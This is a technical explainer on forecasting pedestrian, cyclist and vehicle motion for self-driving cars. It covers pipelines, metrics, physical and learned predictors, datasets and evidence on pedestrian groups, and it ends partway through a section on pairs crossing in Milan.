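# Predicting pedestrian and vehicle motion for self-driving cars, and what modelling groups adds

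## What a motion predictor does in a self-driving car

A self-driving car's motion predictor is the software that forecasts where nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles will be over the next few seconds, based on what the car's sensors have detected so far. It sends these forecasts to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. Research papers usually call the surrounding people and vehicles "agents"; "road users" means the same.

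Most predictors treat every road user as an individual. Because pedestrians often walk together and cars bunch up in traffic, some researchers propose forecasting a group as one unit. Whether this helps depends on what an ordinary predictor already does.

### From sensors to a planned path

Autoware is a free, open-source driving system. Its *Perception component reference implementation design* describes three steps between the sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) and the planner. Detection outputs a list of objects for each frame, each with a position, an orientation, a shape and a class such as "pedestrian". Tracking links these objects across frames, gives each one an ID and estimates its velocity; by default it publishes an updated list ten times a second. Prediction uses the tracked objects and a map of the lanes to output the objects' predicted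 paths, and Autoware does not start the predictor without the map.

Besides those paths, Autoware sends the planner the laser points from obstacles, a map of blind spots and the state of the traffic lights. Apollo is another open-source system, and its *Class Architecture and Overview* lists the route, a detailed road map and the car's own position and state among the planner's inputs. The planner turns these inputs into a series of points, each with a position, speed, acceleration and time, for the car's controls to follow.

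Mistakes at one stage of this chain affect the later stages. In *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers train predictors on clean recorded tracks, whereas a tracker on the road often delivers noisy or incomplete ones. Lidar on its own is also much worse at finding pedestrians than cars. Their survey gives top scores of 56% for pedestrians and 93% for cars on KITTI, a long-standing benchmark.

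Some newer systems replace the separate modules with large neural networks that developers train end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions, but these networks still predict motion. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features, and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those paths. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists driving actions and predictions about other road users as distinct outputs. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) reports more generally that competitive end-to-end systems typically keep prediction as an explicit intermediate task.

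Yao also notes that the one-way chain is a simplification, because the car's plan changes what other road users do. For example, a pedestrian who sees the car slow down may step out sooner. A planner that treats forecasts as fixed ignores these responses and tends to make the car drive too cautiously.

### Horizon, intent and several futures

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. Researchers compare predictors on public datasets with different horizons. Predictors forecast 3 s from 2 s of observed motion in Argoverse 1, 6 s from 5 s in Argoverse 2, and 8 s from 1.1 s in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues built the Waymo dataset and chose its long horizon because they believe safe, human-like planning needs it (*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, 2021).

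Over a short horizon, a predictor can assume that a road user will keep its current velocity. Over several seconds, the outcome depends increasingly on intent, meaning where the road user is heading or which manoeuvre it is about to make. For vehicles, Abdel Madjid and colleagues divide manoeuvres into lateral ones, such as turning or changing lanes, and longitudinal ones, such as braking. The predictor has to infer intent from motion, road layout and cues like an indicator light, which often leave more than one possibility open. For example, a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, and a forecast that averaged the two would have it heading towards the corner between them, where it is least likely to go.

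Predictors therefore put out several futures with a probability for each. In the notation of *Closing the Loop* (2025), slightly simplified, the task is to estimate

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_N \mid C)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the road user's states at the next $N$ time steps and $C$ is the context: everyone's observed motion, the road layout, and traffic lights or speed limits. Waymo's benchmark, as *MotionLM* (2023) describes it, asks for six paths per road user, each with its likelihood.

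### Separate and joint forecasts

A predictor can produce these futures for one road user at a time, which is called "marginal" prediction, or for the whole scene together, which is called "joint" prediction. Ettinger and colleagues note that many marginal predictors use the surrounding traffic as an input, but they do not predict which future of one road user goes with which future of another.

Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, gives an example with two possible futures. In one, the self-driving car proceeds and the cross traffic yields; in the other, the car waits and the cross traffic proceeds. If each future has a probability of 0.5, separate forecasts give the car and the cross traffic each a 0.5 probability of proceeding. A planner that multiplies these figures gets a 25% chance that both go at once and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait,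 although the joint forecast rules out both outcomes. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, identify such inconsistent or colliding paths as a basic limitation of forecasting road users independently.

If ten road users each have six possible futures, there are about 60 million combinations, so a joint predictor has to choose a handful of whole scenes and leave out the rest.

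The benefit to a planner is less clear. Wang took a predictor that forecasts six scenes, each with one path for the self-driving car and one for every other road user, and replaced the learned pairings by matching every car path with every version of the traffic. Each road user's own forecast was unchanged, so the usual error scores were identical. The planner's choice still changed on 3.0% of routes across 1,400 recorded scenarios, and on 8.1% when the planner gave more weight to scenes in which the car's predicted path resembled the path under consideration. But neither version led to reliably better choices when measured against the recorded traffic. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), separate forecasts suited the planner better, because a joint forecast committed the other drivers to one course of action before the planner could explore alternatives.

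### Three forms of output

For example, the predictor might give a pedestrian standing at the kerb a 0.7 probability of waiting and a 0.3 probability of crossing at 1.2 m/s.

As a set of paths, this forecast is two lists of positions, each with a probability. A planner can use it directly by measuring how close the car's planned path comes to each position at the same moment. However, the lists give no margin of error, and a pedestrian who crosses will not be exactly 3.6 m from the kerb after three seconds.

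A Gaussian mixture supplies the margin. It replaces each position with a bell-shaped distribution and adds the bells together:

$$p(y_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, \mathcal{N}(y_t;\, \mu_{k,t},\, \Sigma_{k,t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the position at time $t$, $K$ is the number of futures, and the weights $w_k$ are their probabilities, which sum to one. The mean $\mu_{k,t}$ is the centre of each bell, and the covariance $\Sigma_{k,t}$ is a matrix that gives the size and direction of the spread around it. For the pedestrian, one bell with weight 0.7 stays at the kerb and another with weight 0.3 moves out across the road. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (2026) describes this form as the de facto standard, but adds that developers often simplify the covariance to a circle of fixed size. The spread a planner receives may then reflect a convenient setting more than the uncertainty in this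 pedestrian's motion.

An occupancy grid divides the ground into small cells and gives each one the probability that any part of any road user will be in it at a given time. *Occupancy Flow Fields for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Mahjourian, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses 400 by 400 cells to cover a square of 80 by 80 m, so each cell is 20 cm wide. The pedestrian at the kerb could give a cell there a probability of up to 0.7, and anyone else who might reach that cell would raise it. The grid stays the same size however many people are in the scene, but it doesn't show the planner who is where or how fast they are moving. Mahjourian and colleagues therefore add an arrow of motion to every cell and trace the arrows back to recover identities.

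An occupancy grid already maps the regions to avoid without modelling groups. Anyone who argues that groups help the planner identify those regions has to explain what groups add to the grid.

### How researchers score a forecast

The usual scores measure the distance between forecast and true positions. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of that distance over all time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb does cross, at 1.3 m/s. The positions below are in metres from the kerb.

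| Time | True position | "Waits" (0.7) | Error | "Crosses" (0.3) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 s | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 s | 3.9 | 0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

The "waits" path has an ADE of (1.3 + 2.6 + 3.9) / 3 = 2.6 m and an FDE of 3.9 m. The "crosses" path has an ADE of 0.2 m and an FDE of 0.3 m.

When a predictor outputs several possible paths, benchmarks commonly report the best-of-K error (minADE or minFDE), which is the error of whichever of the K paths turned out closest. In the example, the best-of-2 ADE is an excellent 0.2 m, even though the predictor gave the higher probability to the pedestrian staying put, because the metric does not use the probabilities. A planner has to act before the correct path is known, and if it had relied on the more probable one, the average error would have been 2.6 m, thirteen times the reported figure.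 Yao reports that benchmarks commonly use K = 1, which scores only the most probable path, and K = 6. A best-of-6 score on its own can make a predictor look much better than it is.

Joint forecasts need a stricter version of best-of-k ADE, in which a single predicted scene must match everyone's motion. For example, two pedestrians might both cross at 1.3 m/s while a predictor offers two scenes, each with a different pedestrian crossing at that speed and the other waiting. Scoring each pedestrian separately gives a best-of-2 ADE of zero, because each has a perfect path in one of the scenes. But each scene gets the waiting pedestrian wrong by an average of 2.6 m, so scoring whole scenes gives an ADE of 1.3 m across the two pedestrians.

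All these figures come from comparing forecasts with recordings, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as the main way to evaluate predictors. The alternative is a closed-loop test, in which the planner acts on the forecasts and researchers measure how well it drives.

### A crossing with seventeen road users

Consider a marked crossing without traffic lights. Twelve pedestrians are near it, in three groups of four, along with two cyclists and three cars. A self-driving car is 40 m away and travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), so it will reach the crossing in 4 s. In that time a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s covers 5.2 m, which is more than the 3.5 m width of the car's lane.

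A pedestrian who is in the lane now and keeps walking will have left it within 2.7 s, before the car arrives. The pedestrians who will be in the lane when the car arrives are now between 1.7 and 5.2 m short of it. A car that reacted only to current positions would therefore slow down for pedestrians who will be gone by the time it arrives, but not for those who will be in front of it.

Even with good brakes, a car that waits until a pedestrian enters its lane may be unable to stop in time. Wang's planner limits braking to 4 m/s², and at that rate a car stops from speed $v$ in a distance of $v^2/2a$, or 12.5 m from 10 m/s. A car 40 m from a crossing can therefore wait another 2.75 s before braking. If a pedestrian standing 1 m from the lane sets off when the car is 12.5 m from the crossing, they enter the lane 0.77 s later, with the car 4.8 m away. If the car starts braking then, it is still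 doing 7.8 m/s when it reaches the crossing. With twice the braking force it would still need 6.25 m to stop, and these figures leave out the time the software needs to notice and respond. To stop before the crossing, the car has to predict that the pedestrian will enter the lane and start braking while the lane is still empty.

Predicting six futures for each of the seventeen road users produces 102 paths, which the car would recompute ten times a second if its predictor ran as often as a tracker like Autoware's. Many scenes are busier, with more than 32 road users in 46% of those Ettinger and colleagues examined. Counting each group of four pedestrians as one unit would reduce the seventeen road users to eight units.

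In *Motion Prediction of Multi-agent systems with Multi-view clustering*, James and Bakolas (2024) argue that this reduction saves computation, because the car has fewer things to forecast. They also argue that grouping shows the planner which regions to avoid, because a group's forecast marks the denser areas where people may be.

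## Forecasting pedestrians, cyclists and cars in the same scene

Pedestrians can stop suddenly, turn round or step sideways, while a moving car has to follow a curve to turn and needs several metres to slow down. A motion predictor for a mixed scene has to allow for these differences. Programmers can write them in as physical rules or train a neural network to learn them from recorded traffic.

### Constant velocity and turning limits

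The simplest physical model assumes that every road user keeps its current velocity $v$, so a road user at $x_0$ will be at $x_0 + vt$ after a time $t$. The model needs no training data and does not account for the effect of other road users.

Straight-line prediction often does well, because most road users go straight most of the time. In *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026), 74% of the 24,984 test scenes from Argoverse 2 have a straight path. In *GAMMA* (2019), Luo, Cai and colleagues compared predictors on pedestrian recordings with a horizon of 4.8 s. Outside a hotel, where people mostly walked in straight lines, a straight-line fit to each person's past positions had an average error of 0.39 m, compared with 0.79 m for Social LSTM, an influential early neural predictor.

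Straight lines fail when someone turns, but for cars and bicycles a predictor can rule out many turns in advance. The usual "bicycle model" gives a vehicle one front wheel and one rear wheel, neither of which can slide sideways. If the wheels are a distance $L$ apart and the front one points at an angle $\delta$ to the frame, the vehicle follows a circle of radius

$$R = \frac{L}{\tan\delta}$$

For a car with $L$ = 2.8 m and its front wheels turned 30°, the turning radius is 4.8 m. At higher speeds the tyres' grip sets a stricter limit, because a turn needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$. If this acceleration can't exceed 4 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs a radius of at least 25 m. After one second it will be about 10 m ahead and at most 2 m to either side of its original line, and its heading will have changed by at most 23°. A cyclist at 5 m/s under the same limit can turn through 46° in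 that second, and a pedestrian can turn round completely.

### The social force model

Neither of these models takes other people into account. The social force model does, by treating pedestrians as particles that are drawn towards their goals and pushed away from obstacles and from each other. Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published it in 1995, and Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, count it among the approaches that dominated the field before neural networks. In its simplest form, the acceleration of pedestrian $i$ is

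$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{v_i^0 - v_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} A\, e^{-d_{ij}/B}\, n_{ij}$$

The first term pulls the pedestrian's velocity $v_i$ towards the velocity they want, $v_i^0$, over a time $\tau$ of about half a second. The second term is the repulsion from every other pedestrian $j$. It depends on the distance $d_{ij}$ between the two pedestrians and acts along $n_{ij}$, the direction from $j$ to $i$. Helbing and Molnár's constants amount to $A$ = 7 m/s² and $B$ = 0.3 m for a neighbour who is standing still. For a moving neighbour, Helbing and Molnár stretched the repulsion in the neighbour's direction of travel.

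Suppose a pedestrian is walking at their preferred 1.3 m/s towards someone who is standing 0.5 m ahead. The first term is zero, and the repulsion is

$$7 \times e^{-0.5/0.3} \approx 1.3 \text{ m/s}^2$$

directly backwards, which takes 0.13 m/s off the pedestrian's speed in a tenth of a second. At a distance of 1 m the repulsion would be only 0.25 m/s². If the other person stood slightly to one side, part of the force would push sideways and the predicted path would bend round them.

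Finet and colleagues report that neural networks have consistently had much lower errors than physical models on the standard benchmarks, and cite Social LSTM outperforming the social force model. But the ranking depends on which versions researchers compare. In Luo and colleagues' test on five pedestrian scenes, a social-force predictor had an average error of 0.55 m, compared with 0.72 m for Social LSTM. Finet and colleagues also describe an earlier review in which neural networks were more accurate locally, but hand-built models captured collective behaviour better.

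### How GAMMA adds shape and limits on motion

The social force model suits pedestrians, who can accelerate in any direction. The same formula could push a car sideways into the next lane, which is a motion real cars can't make. GAMMA instead computes which velocities each road user can reach and picks one that avoids a collision.

Luo and colleagues compute a set of allowed velocities, $K$, in advance for each type of road user, such as a pedestrian, bicycle, car, bus or truck. They simulate a range of speeds and directions and keep those that the person or vehicle can follow closely. A pedestrian's set extends in every direction, whereas a car's lies mostly ahead of it.

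GAMMA also represents every road user's outline as a polygon, whereas earlier methods of this kind used a disc. A disc that covers a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide has a radius of 2.4 m, so it extends 1.5 m beyond each side of the car. A pedestrian standing 1 m from the car door would therefore count as hit.

For each pair on course to collide within a set time, GAMMA calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision. It then divides this change between the two. If they need to change by 0.6 m/s and share the work equally, each changes by 0.3 m/s. The shares depend on type and distance: a car does more of the avoiding when the two are far apart, and a pedestrian does more when they are close, because it is easier for a person to step aside. All these requirements together leave a set of safe velocities, $G$. The prediction is the velocity in both sets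 that is closest to the one the road user prefers:

$$v^{\text{new}} = \underset{v \,\in\, K \cap G}{\arg\min}\; \lVert v - v^{\text{pref}} \rVert$$

GAMMA moves every road user forward one time step at these velocities and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast period. It estimates each road user's preferred velocity by checking whether constant velocity or constant acceleration better fits their past motion. It estimates how far away they notice others, and what share of the avoiding they do, in the same way.

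Luo and colleagues tested the parts separately on recordings of a crossing without traffic lights, used by cars, vans, buses, bicycles, motorcycles, electric tricycles and pedestrians.

| Version of GAMMA | ADE over 4.8 s |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.64 m |
| Everyone prefers their current velocity | 0.96 m |
| Discs instead of polygons | 0.84 m |
| Everyone can move in any direction | 0.68 m |
| Same attention for everyone | 0.65 m |
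| Same share of avoidance for everyone | 0.65 m |

Shape mattered much more than the limits on motion, at least at this one crossing. The road users still avoid each other in both versions, so the last two rows don't show that interaction is unimportant.

A comparison with PORCA, a similar geometric method without type-specific shapes or limits, supports the same conclusion. On pedestrians alone, average errors were almost equal, at 0.37 m for GAMMA and 0.39 m for PORCA. On two mixed-traffic datasets, GAMMA's average error was 0.48 m and PORCA's was 0.62 m.

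### Inside a learned predictor

Most current predictors have no explicit rules about avoiding collisions. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, ModeSeq, and a faster version, Parallel ModeSeq. ModeSeq won the 2024 Waymo contest for predictors that don't use lidar data, and Parallel ModeSeq won the 2025 contest for predicting interactions.

The network takes in each road user's recent position, velocity, heading, size and type at each time step. It also takes in a map, given as a set of shapes, such as lanes, labelled with the traffic rules that apply. An encoder turns each of these items into a vector of 128 numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what the numbers stand for, by adjusting them until they help the network predict recorded paths.

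The vectors then exchange information through a mechanism called attention. For road user $i$, the network computes a score for each other road user $j$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{D}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D}\right)}, \qquad \text{update}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, u_j$$

Here $D$ is the length of the vectors. The network learns transformations that produce the "query" $q_i$ from the vector of the road user receiving the information, and the "key" $k_j$ and "value" $u_j$ from the vector of the one supplying it. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a scaled score of 2 for an approaching car, 1 for the person beside them and 0 for a cyclist riding away. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the pedestrian's new vector draws mostly on the car's value.

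ModeSeq's encoder uses attention to connect each road user with its own past, then with the map and with the other road users. It goes through all three steps twice. After that, a pedestrian's vector can reflect that a car is slowing down and that both are at a marked crossing.

A decoder turns the result into six possible futures. It starts with a learned vector for each future and combines it with the information about the scene. Many predictors generate the six independently, so some may be almost identical. ModeSeq generates each future using those before it, which encourages it to cover something new. A small network then converts each vector into a path and a confidence score. To avoid duplicates, *TrajFlow* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead produces 64 paths, then filters out those that end close to a higher-scoring path until six are left.

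Training is difficult because each recording contains only one of the possible futures. The common solution is to correct only the predicted path closest to the recorded one. Zhou and colleagues instead correct the first predicted path in the sequence that is close enough, and lower the confidence of the others. On Waymo's validation data, this reduced the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6%, but raised the average error of the best of six predicted paths from 0.556 m to 0.570 m.

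For joint forecasts, Parallel ModeSeq adds another round of attention between the road users in each candidate scene before it produces their paths, and gives the whole scene one score. TrajFlow predicts six paths for each of two road users, forms all 36 pairs and keeps the six with the highest product of probabilities. This method can pair incompatible paths. On Waymo's interaction test, TrajFlow had an average best-of-6 error of 0.94 m and missed in 41.8% of cases, compared with 0.77 m and 37.8% for Parallel ModeSeq. The two systems differ in other ways, so Parallel ModeSeq's joint decoding may account for only part of the gap.

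### Where the predictor uses the class

In ModeSeq, a road user's class is simply one of the inputs. Other predictors build it in more deeply.

Some predictors have separate parameters for each class of road user. Trajectron++, a 2020 predictor that researchers still use as a baseline, has different encoders for pedestrians and vehicles. De Almeida, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object in *Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents* that this approach scales badly, since every new class needs its own network. The network for a rare class would also have few training examples.

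Others use separate anchors for each class, which are typical end points that the decoder starts from and adjusts. MTR, a 2022 predictor, finds 64 anchors per class by clustering the end points of recorded paths. A pedestrian's anchors lie within a few metres of their current position, while a car's extend far down the road.

The outputs can also differ by type of road user. Trajectron++ predicts how a vehicle will turn and accelerate, then calculates its path from that, so a predicted car can't slide sideways. For pedestrians it predicts velocities, with no limit on turning.

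All of these depend on the perception software getting each road user's class right. To reduce that dependence, a predictor called HAICU takes in the probability of every class instead of a single label.

De Almeida and colleagues tested how much class labels help by training several predictors with and without them. In a laboratory where people had jobs such as carrying a box or a bucket, labels for those jobs reduced the average error of a transformer (a network built on attention) from 0.72 m to 0.67 m over 4.8 s. On drone recordings of the Stanford campus, labels for pedestrians, cyclists and cars reduced the transformer's error only from 34.6 to 34.2 pixels. A simpler recurrent network did slightly worse with the labels, at 34.1 pixels instead of 34.0. Both campus differences are smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. The labels probably added little there because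 the predictors already had information about everyone's speed, which is usually enough to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian.

### Results by class

Zhou and colleagues report results by class for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The leaderboard averages the scores at 3, 5 and 8 s, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). All the errors below are best-of-6. The individual results come from several ModeSeq models combined, and the joint results, which cover interacting pairs, come from Parallel ModeSeq.

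| Class | ADE, individual | FDE, individual | Misses, individual | ADE, joint | FDE, joint | Misses, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.68 m | 1.40 m | 11% | 0.79 m | 1.69 m | 28% |
| Pedestrian | 0.34 m | 0.71 m | 8% | 0.61 m | 1.32 m | 36% |
| Cyclist | 0.69 m | 1.41 m | 17% | 0.92 m | 2.06 m | 49% |

Pedestrians have the smallest errors in metres, but they cover the least ground. In 5.3 s, the average of the three horizons, a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s covers 6.9 m, so a final error of 0.71 m is about 10% of the distance. An error of 1.41 m is about 5% for a cyclist at 5 m/s, and 1.40 m is under 3% for a car at a steady 10 m/s. At these speeds, a forecast of no movement would be wrong by 3.9 m for the pedestrian after three seconds and by 30 m for the car.

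The miss rate partly corrects for this, because Waymo's limits depend on speed. At 8 s, a forecast for a fast vehicle counts as correct if it is within 3 m to the side and 6 m along the vehicle's path. For a pedestrian, the limits are half that, 1.5 m and 3 m. Pedestrians still have the lowest miss rate on individual forecasts. But 3 m is nearly the width of a lane, so a forecast that leaves a pedestrian at the kerb can count as correct when the person is in front of the car.

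Pedestrians look harder to predict than vehicles when the predictor has to rank its six candidate paths correctly. Waymo's main score, mean average precision, is higher when the predictor gives its highest confidence to a path that matches the true one. ModeSeq scores 0.51 for vehicles, 0.47 for pedestrians and 0.42 for cyclists.

The joint test also reverses the order of the miss rates for pedestrians and vehicles. This could mean pedestrians are harder to predict when they interact with someone, but the other member of the pair may be a vehicle, and its errors count too.

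Zhou and colleagues report ModeSeq's results on Argoverse 2 for all classes together. Over 6 s, it has a best-of-6 ADE of 0.63 m, an FDE of 1.26 m and a miss rate of 14%. *HiMAP* (2026) defines a miss here as a final error of more than 2 m, whatever the road user's speed. Two metres is about a quarter of the distance a pedestrian walks in 6 s, but a thirtieth of the distance a car covers in that time at 10 m/s.

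These overall figures barely reflect how well a predictor handles pedestrians or cyclists. According to *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, the road user to be predicted is a vehicle in 22,932 of the test scenes, a pedestrian in 1,589 and a cyclist or motorcyclist in 463. If a predictor's error for cyclists and motorcyclists grew by a metre, its overall score would get worse by less than 2 cm. Waymo's overall score weights the three classes equally, so the same change would add 33 cm to it.

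### Rare classes and places without lanes

The datasets that researchers use to train and test predictors differ greatly in who appears in them.

| Dataset | Setting | Road users |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 (test scenes) | Streets in six US cities | 92% vehicles, 6% pedestrians, 2% cyclists and motorcyclists |
| Stanford Drone (seven scenes) | University campus | 65% pedestrians, 34% cyclists, 1% cars |
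| ETH/UCY | Campuses, pavements and plazas | 2,206 pedestrians |
| PINNS | Four sites with shared road space | 457 pedestrians, 189 vehicles |

Cyclists are also scarce in perception data. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that they often make up a small share of labelled objects in street images, and that one dataset, LLVIP, counts them as pedestrians. A detector trained on such labels could pass a cyclist to the predictor as an unusually fast pedestrian.

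Cyclists are hard to predict even when they are well represented in the data. They make up a third of the data in the Stanford scenes that de Almeida and colleagues used, yet the recurrent network's average error was 64 pixels for cyclists and 19 for pedestrians. Cyclists move faster than pedestrians and can turn more freely than cars. Cars were the rarest class and had the smallest error, at 8 pixels, but that figure varied by 7 pixels from one random split to the next. The test included too few cars to establish which predictor handles them best.

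Because neural networks need many examples, de Almeida and colleagues also tried a simpler method. It divides the ground into cells and records the speeds and directions in which people have moved through each one, with a separate map for each class. It forecasts by starting from the road user's current velocity and adjusting it towards the velocities typical of the cell. In two laboratory scenarios with only 10% of the data for training, it had lower errors than the neural networks. On the campus data, its best-of-3 error was lower than that of networks producing several futures, however much training data they had. With 90% of the data and a single forecast, its error was about the same as the recurrent network's, at 34.2 pixels against 34.0. The method needs earlier recordings from the same place, which a car may not have for a street it has never driven down.

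On an ordinary road, the map helps predict where a car is likely to go. It helps much less in places without lanes, such as car parks and shared streets, where pedestrians and vehicles also come closer together. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes*, built the PINNS dataset from public surveillance videos of such places. At crossroads in the United States and Japan, the closest distance between pedestrians and vehicles was most often 3 to 8 m. In a street in Surat Thani, Thailand, they passed much closer, and their speeds overlapped.

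Peng and colleagues trained Trajectron++ on these recordings to forecast the next 4.8 s of motion from the previous 3.2 s. The ADE was 0.96 m for pedestrians and 1.90 m for vehicles. On the five pedestrian-only scenes of ETH/UCY, the same predictor's published errors range from 0.22 to 0.71 m. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the close and complicated encounters in their data. It may also be due to the average error of 0.28 m in converting video positions to ground positions, or to the dataset, which contains only 646 road users and doesn't yet include maps. The dataset also has no cyclists, so researchers can't use it to test how a predictor handles them in a shared street.

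### What these models learn about groups

None of these predictors receives information about who is with whom. The physical models treat a companion as just another obstacle. With repulsion alone, the social force model makes two friends walking side by side drift apart. Helbing and Molnár allowed for an extra attractive force between friends to prevent this, but GAMMA has no such force.

A learned predictor could learn to recognise companions without group labels. If two people have kept 0.7 m apart while walking at the same speed, and similar pairs in the training data stayed together, attending to one helps to predict the other. The network could also learn that when one stops, the other usually does too. But neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues checked whether pedestrians' attention weights are higher for their companions than for strangers, which is a separate question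 from whether attention to neighbours improves forecasts at all.

The network may learn which pedestrians are walking together, but it gives the planner individual paths rather than a list of groups. If those paths are forecast separately, one friend may be predicted to cross while the other waits. A joint forecast can keep them together, but Waymo's interaction test scores only pairs, so a good result there doesn't show that a predictor can keep a group of four together.

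Waymo also measures how often the highest-ranked forecast runs into another object. This happens for 26% of pedestrians and 5% of vehicles with ModeSeq, and for 29% and 13% with Parallel ModeSeq's joint forecasts. People who walk together are so close that an error of 30 or 40 cm can make them collide, which suggests that the networks haven't fully learned how companions keep their distance. Some of the overlaps may be real, though, because the boxes around two people walking arm in arm can overlap in the recording itself.

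de Almeida and colleagues' laboratory data include visitors who walked in groups and visitors who walked alone. Their predictors forecast each person without looking at anyone else. Even so, the transformer's average error was slightly lower for people in groups, at 0.74 m, than for people on their own, at 0.79 m. Labelling each visitor as "group" or "alone" reduced these errors to 0.68 m and 0.75 m. The label can tell the network how people in groups tend to move, but not which other people belong to the same group.

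## How road users behave in groups

Forecasting a group as one unit works best if its members move together and make the same decisions. Most of the evidence on this comes from pedestrians, and much of it from companions such as friends, couples and families. In *The Walking Behaviour of Pedestrian Social Groups*, Moussaïd, Perozo and colleagues (2010) count people as a group only if they have social ties and intend to walk together. A self-driving car can't observe social ties or intentions directly, so the groups it identifies may also include strangers waiting at the same kerb.

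### How many pedestrians walk in groups

Papers often repeat that 50 to 70% of pedestrians walk in groups. The range comes from two sets of video recordings that Moussaïd and colleagues made in Toulouse, France, neither of them at a road crossing. In spring 2006 they tracked 1,098 people in a public place on the afternoon of a working day, and 55% were in groups. In spring 2007 they tracked 3,461 people on a crowded shopping street on a Saturday afternoon, and 70% were in groups. They identified companions by signs such as talking, laughing and gesturing.

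Later papers tend to cite the share of pedestrians in groups without giving the setting. *Investigating the Role of Pedestrian Groups in Shared Spaces through Simulation Modeling* (Ahmed, Johora and Müller, 2022) cites the Toulouse study for the statement that groups make up 70% of the crowd. The similar range of 55 to 70% in *Identification of social groups and waiting pedestrians at railway platforms* (2023) is a different measure, the share of group members on a Zürich platform who were in pairs.

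The figures are very different in other places. *Social groups in pedestrian crowds* (Nicolas and Hassan, 2021) collects counts from earlier studies. *Crossing Behaviour of Social Groups* (Gorrini, Crociani and colleagues, 2017) reports a count of 585 pedestrians at a Milan crossing without traffic lights. *Shifting Patterns of Social Interaction* (Salazar-Miranda, Fan and colleagues, 2024) is based on a software analysis of videos of four US sites, filmed around 1980 and again around 2010.

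| Place | Pedestrians in groups | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fairs in Germany | 97% | Nicolas and Hassan |
| Shopping street, Toulouse, Saturday | 70% | Moussaïd and colleagues |
| Public place, Toulouse, working day | 55% | Moussaïd and colleagues |
| Steps of the Metropolitan Museum, New York | 52% | Salazar-Miranda and colleagues |
| Crossing without lights, Milan | 35% | Gorrini and colleagues |
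| Chestnut Street, Philadelphia | 21% | Salazar-Miranda and colleagues |
| Underground passage, Osaka | 18% | Nicolas and Hassan |

Nicolas and Hassan conclude that an average across all settings makes little sense. The counts also depend on who or what does the counting. In Milan, two people who watched the same video agreed only moderately on who was with whom. The software for the American sites grouped people who stayed within 1.9 m of each other and moved the same way for more than two seconds, so it may have grouped some strangers together.

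For a designer, the size of groups matters as much as the share of people in them. The crossing described earlier had twelve pedestrians in three groups of four, but groups of four companions are rare. Only 4 or 5% of the people in Toulouse were in a group of that size, and in Milan about 1% were in any group larger than three. With Milan's mix of group sizes, twelve pedestrians would make about ten units, counting each person alone as one. With the mix from the Saturday shopping street, they would make about seven. To reduce them to three units, the car's software would usually have to group strangers together.

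### How companions walk

The groups in Toulouse walked side by side where there was room. The two members of a pair were about 0.8 m apart, centre to centre, and a group of four spread over about 2.6 m. On the busier street, companions moved closer together, and groups of three or four bent into a V or U shape with the middle members slightly behind. Moussaïd and colleagues think this shape helps people to see and talk to each other.

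Larger groups also walked more slowly. On the busy street, the line Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data gives 1.16 m/s for a person alone and 0.92 m/s for a group of four. In the quieter place, the difference was half as large. Nicolas and Hassan found the same pattern in studies from several countries, although speeds varied a lot with age, the purpose of the walk and how crowded the place was.

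Very large groups are less likely to stay together. People at opposite ends of a row of ten can't easily talk, so Moussaïd and colleagues expect such a group to break into clusters of two to four.

### Pairs at a crossing in Milan

Gorrini and colleagues filmed the Milan crossing for 73 minutes in 2015 and tracked 27 people walking alone and 11 pairs. They divided each crossing into three phases. Pedestrians approached at a steady speed, slowed near the kerb to judge the traffic, and sped up again to cross.

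| | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when approaching | 1.28 m/s | 1.12 m/s |
| Speed when judging the traffic | 0.94 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Speed when crossing | 1.35 m/s | 1.13 m/s |

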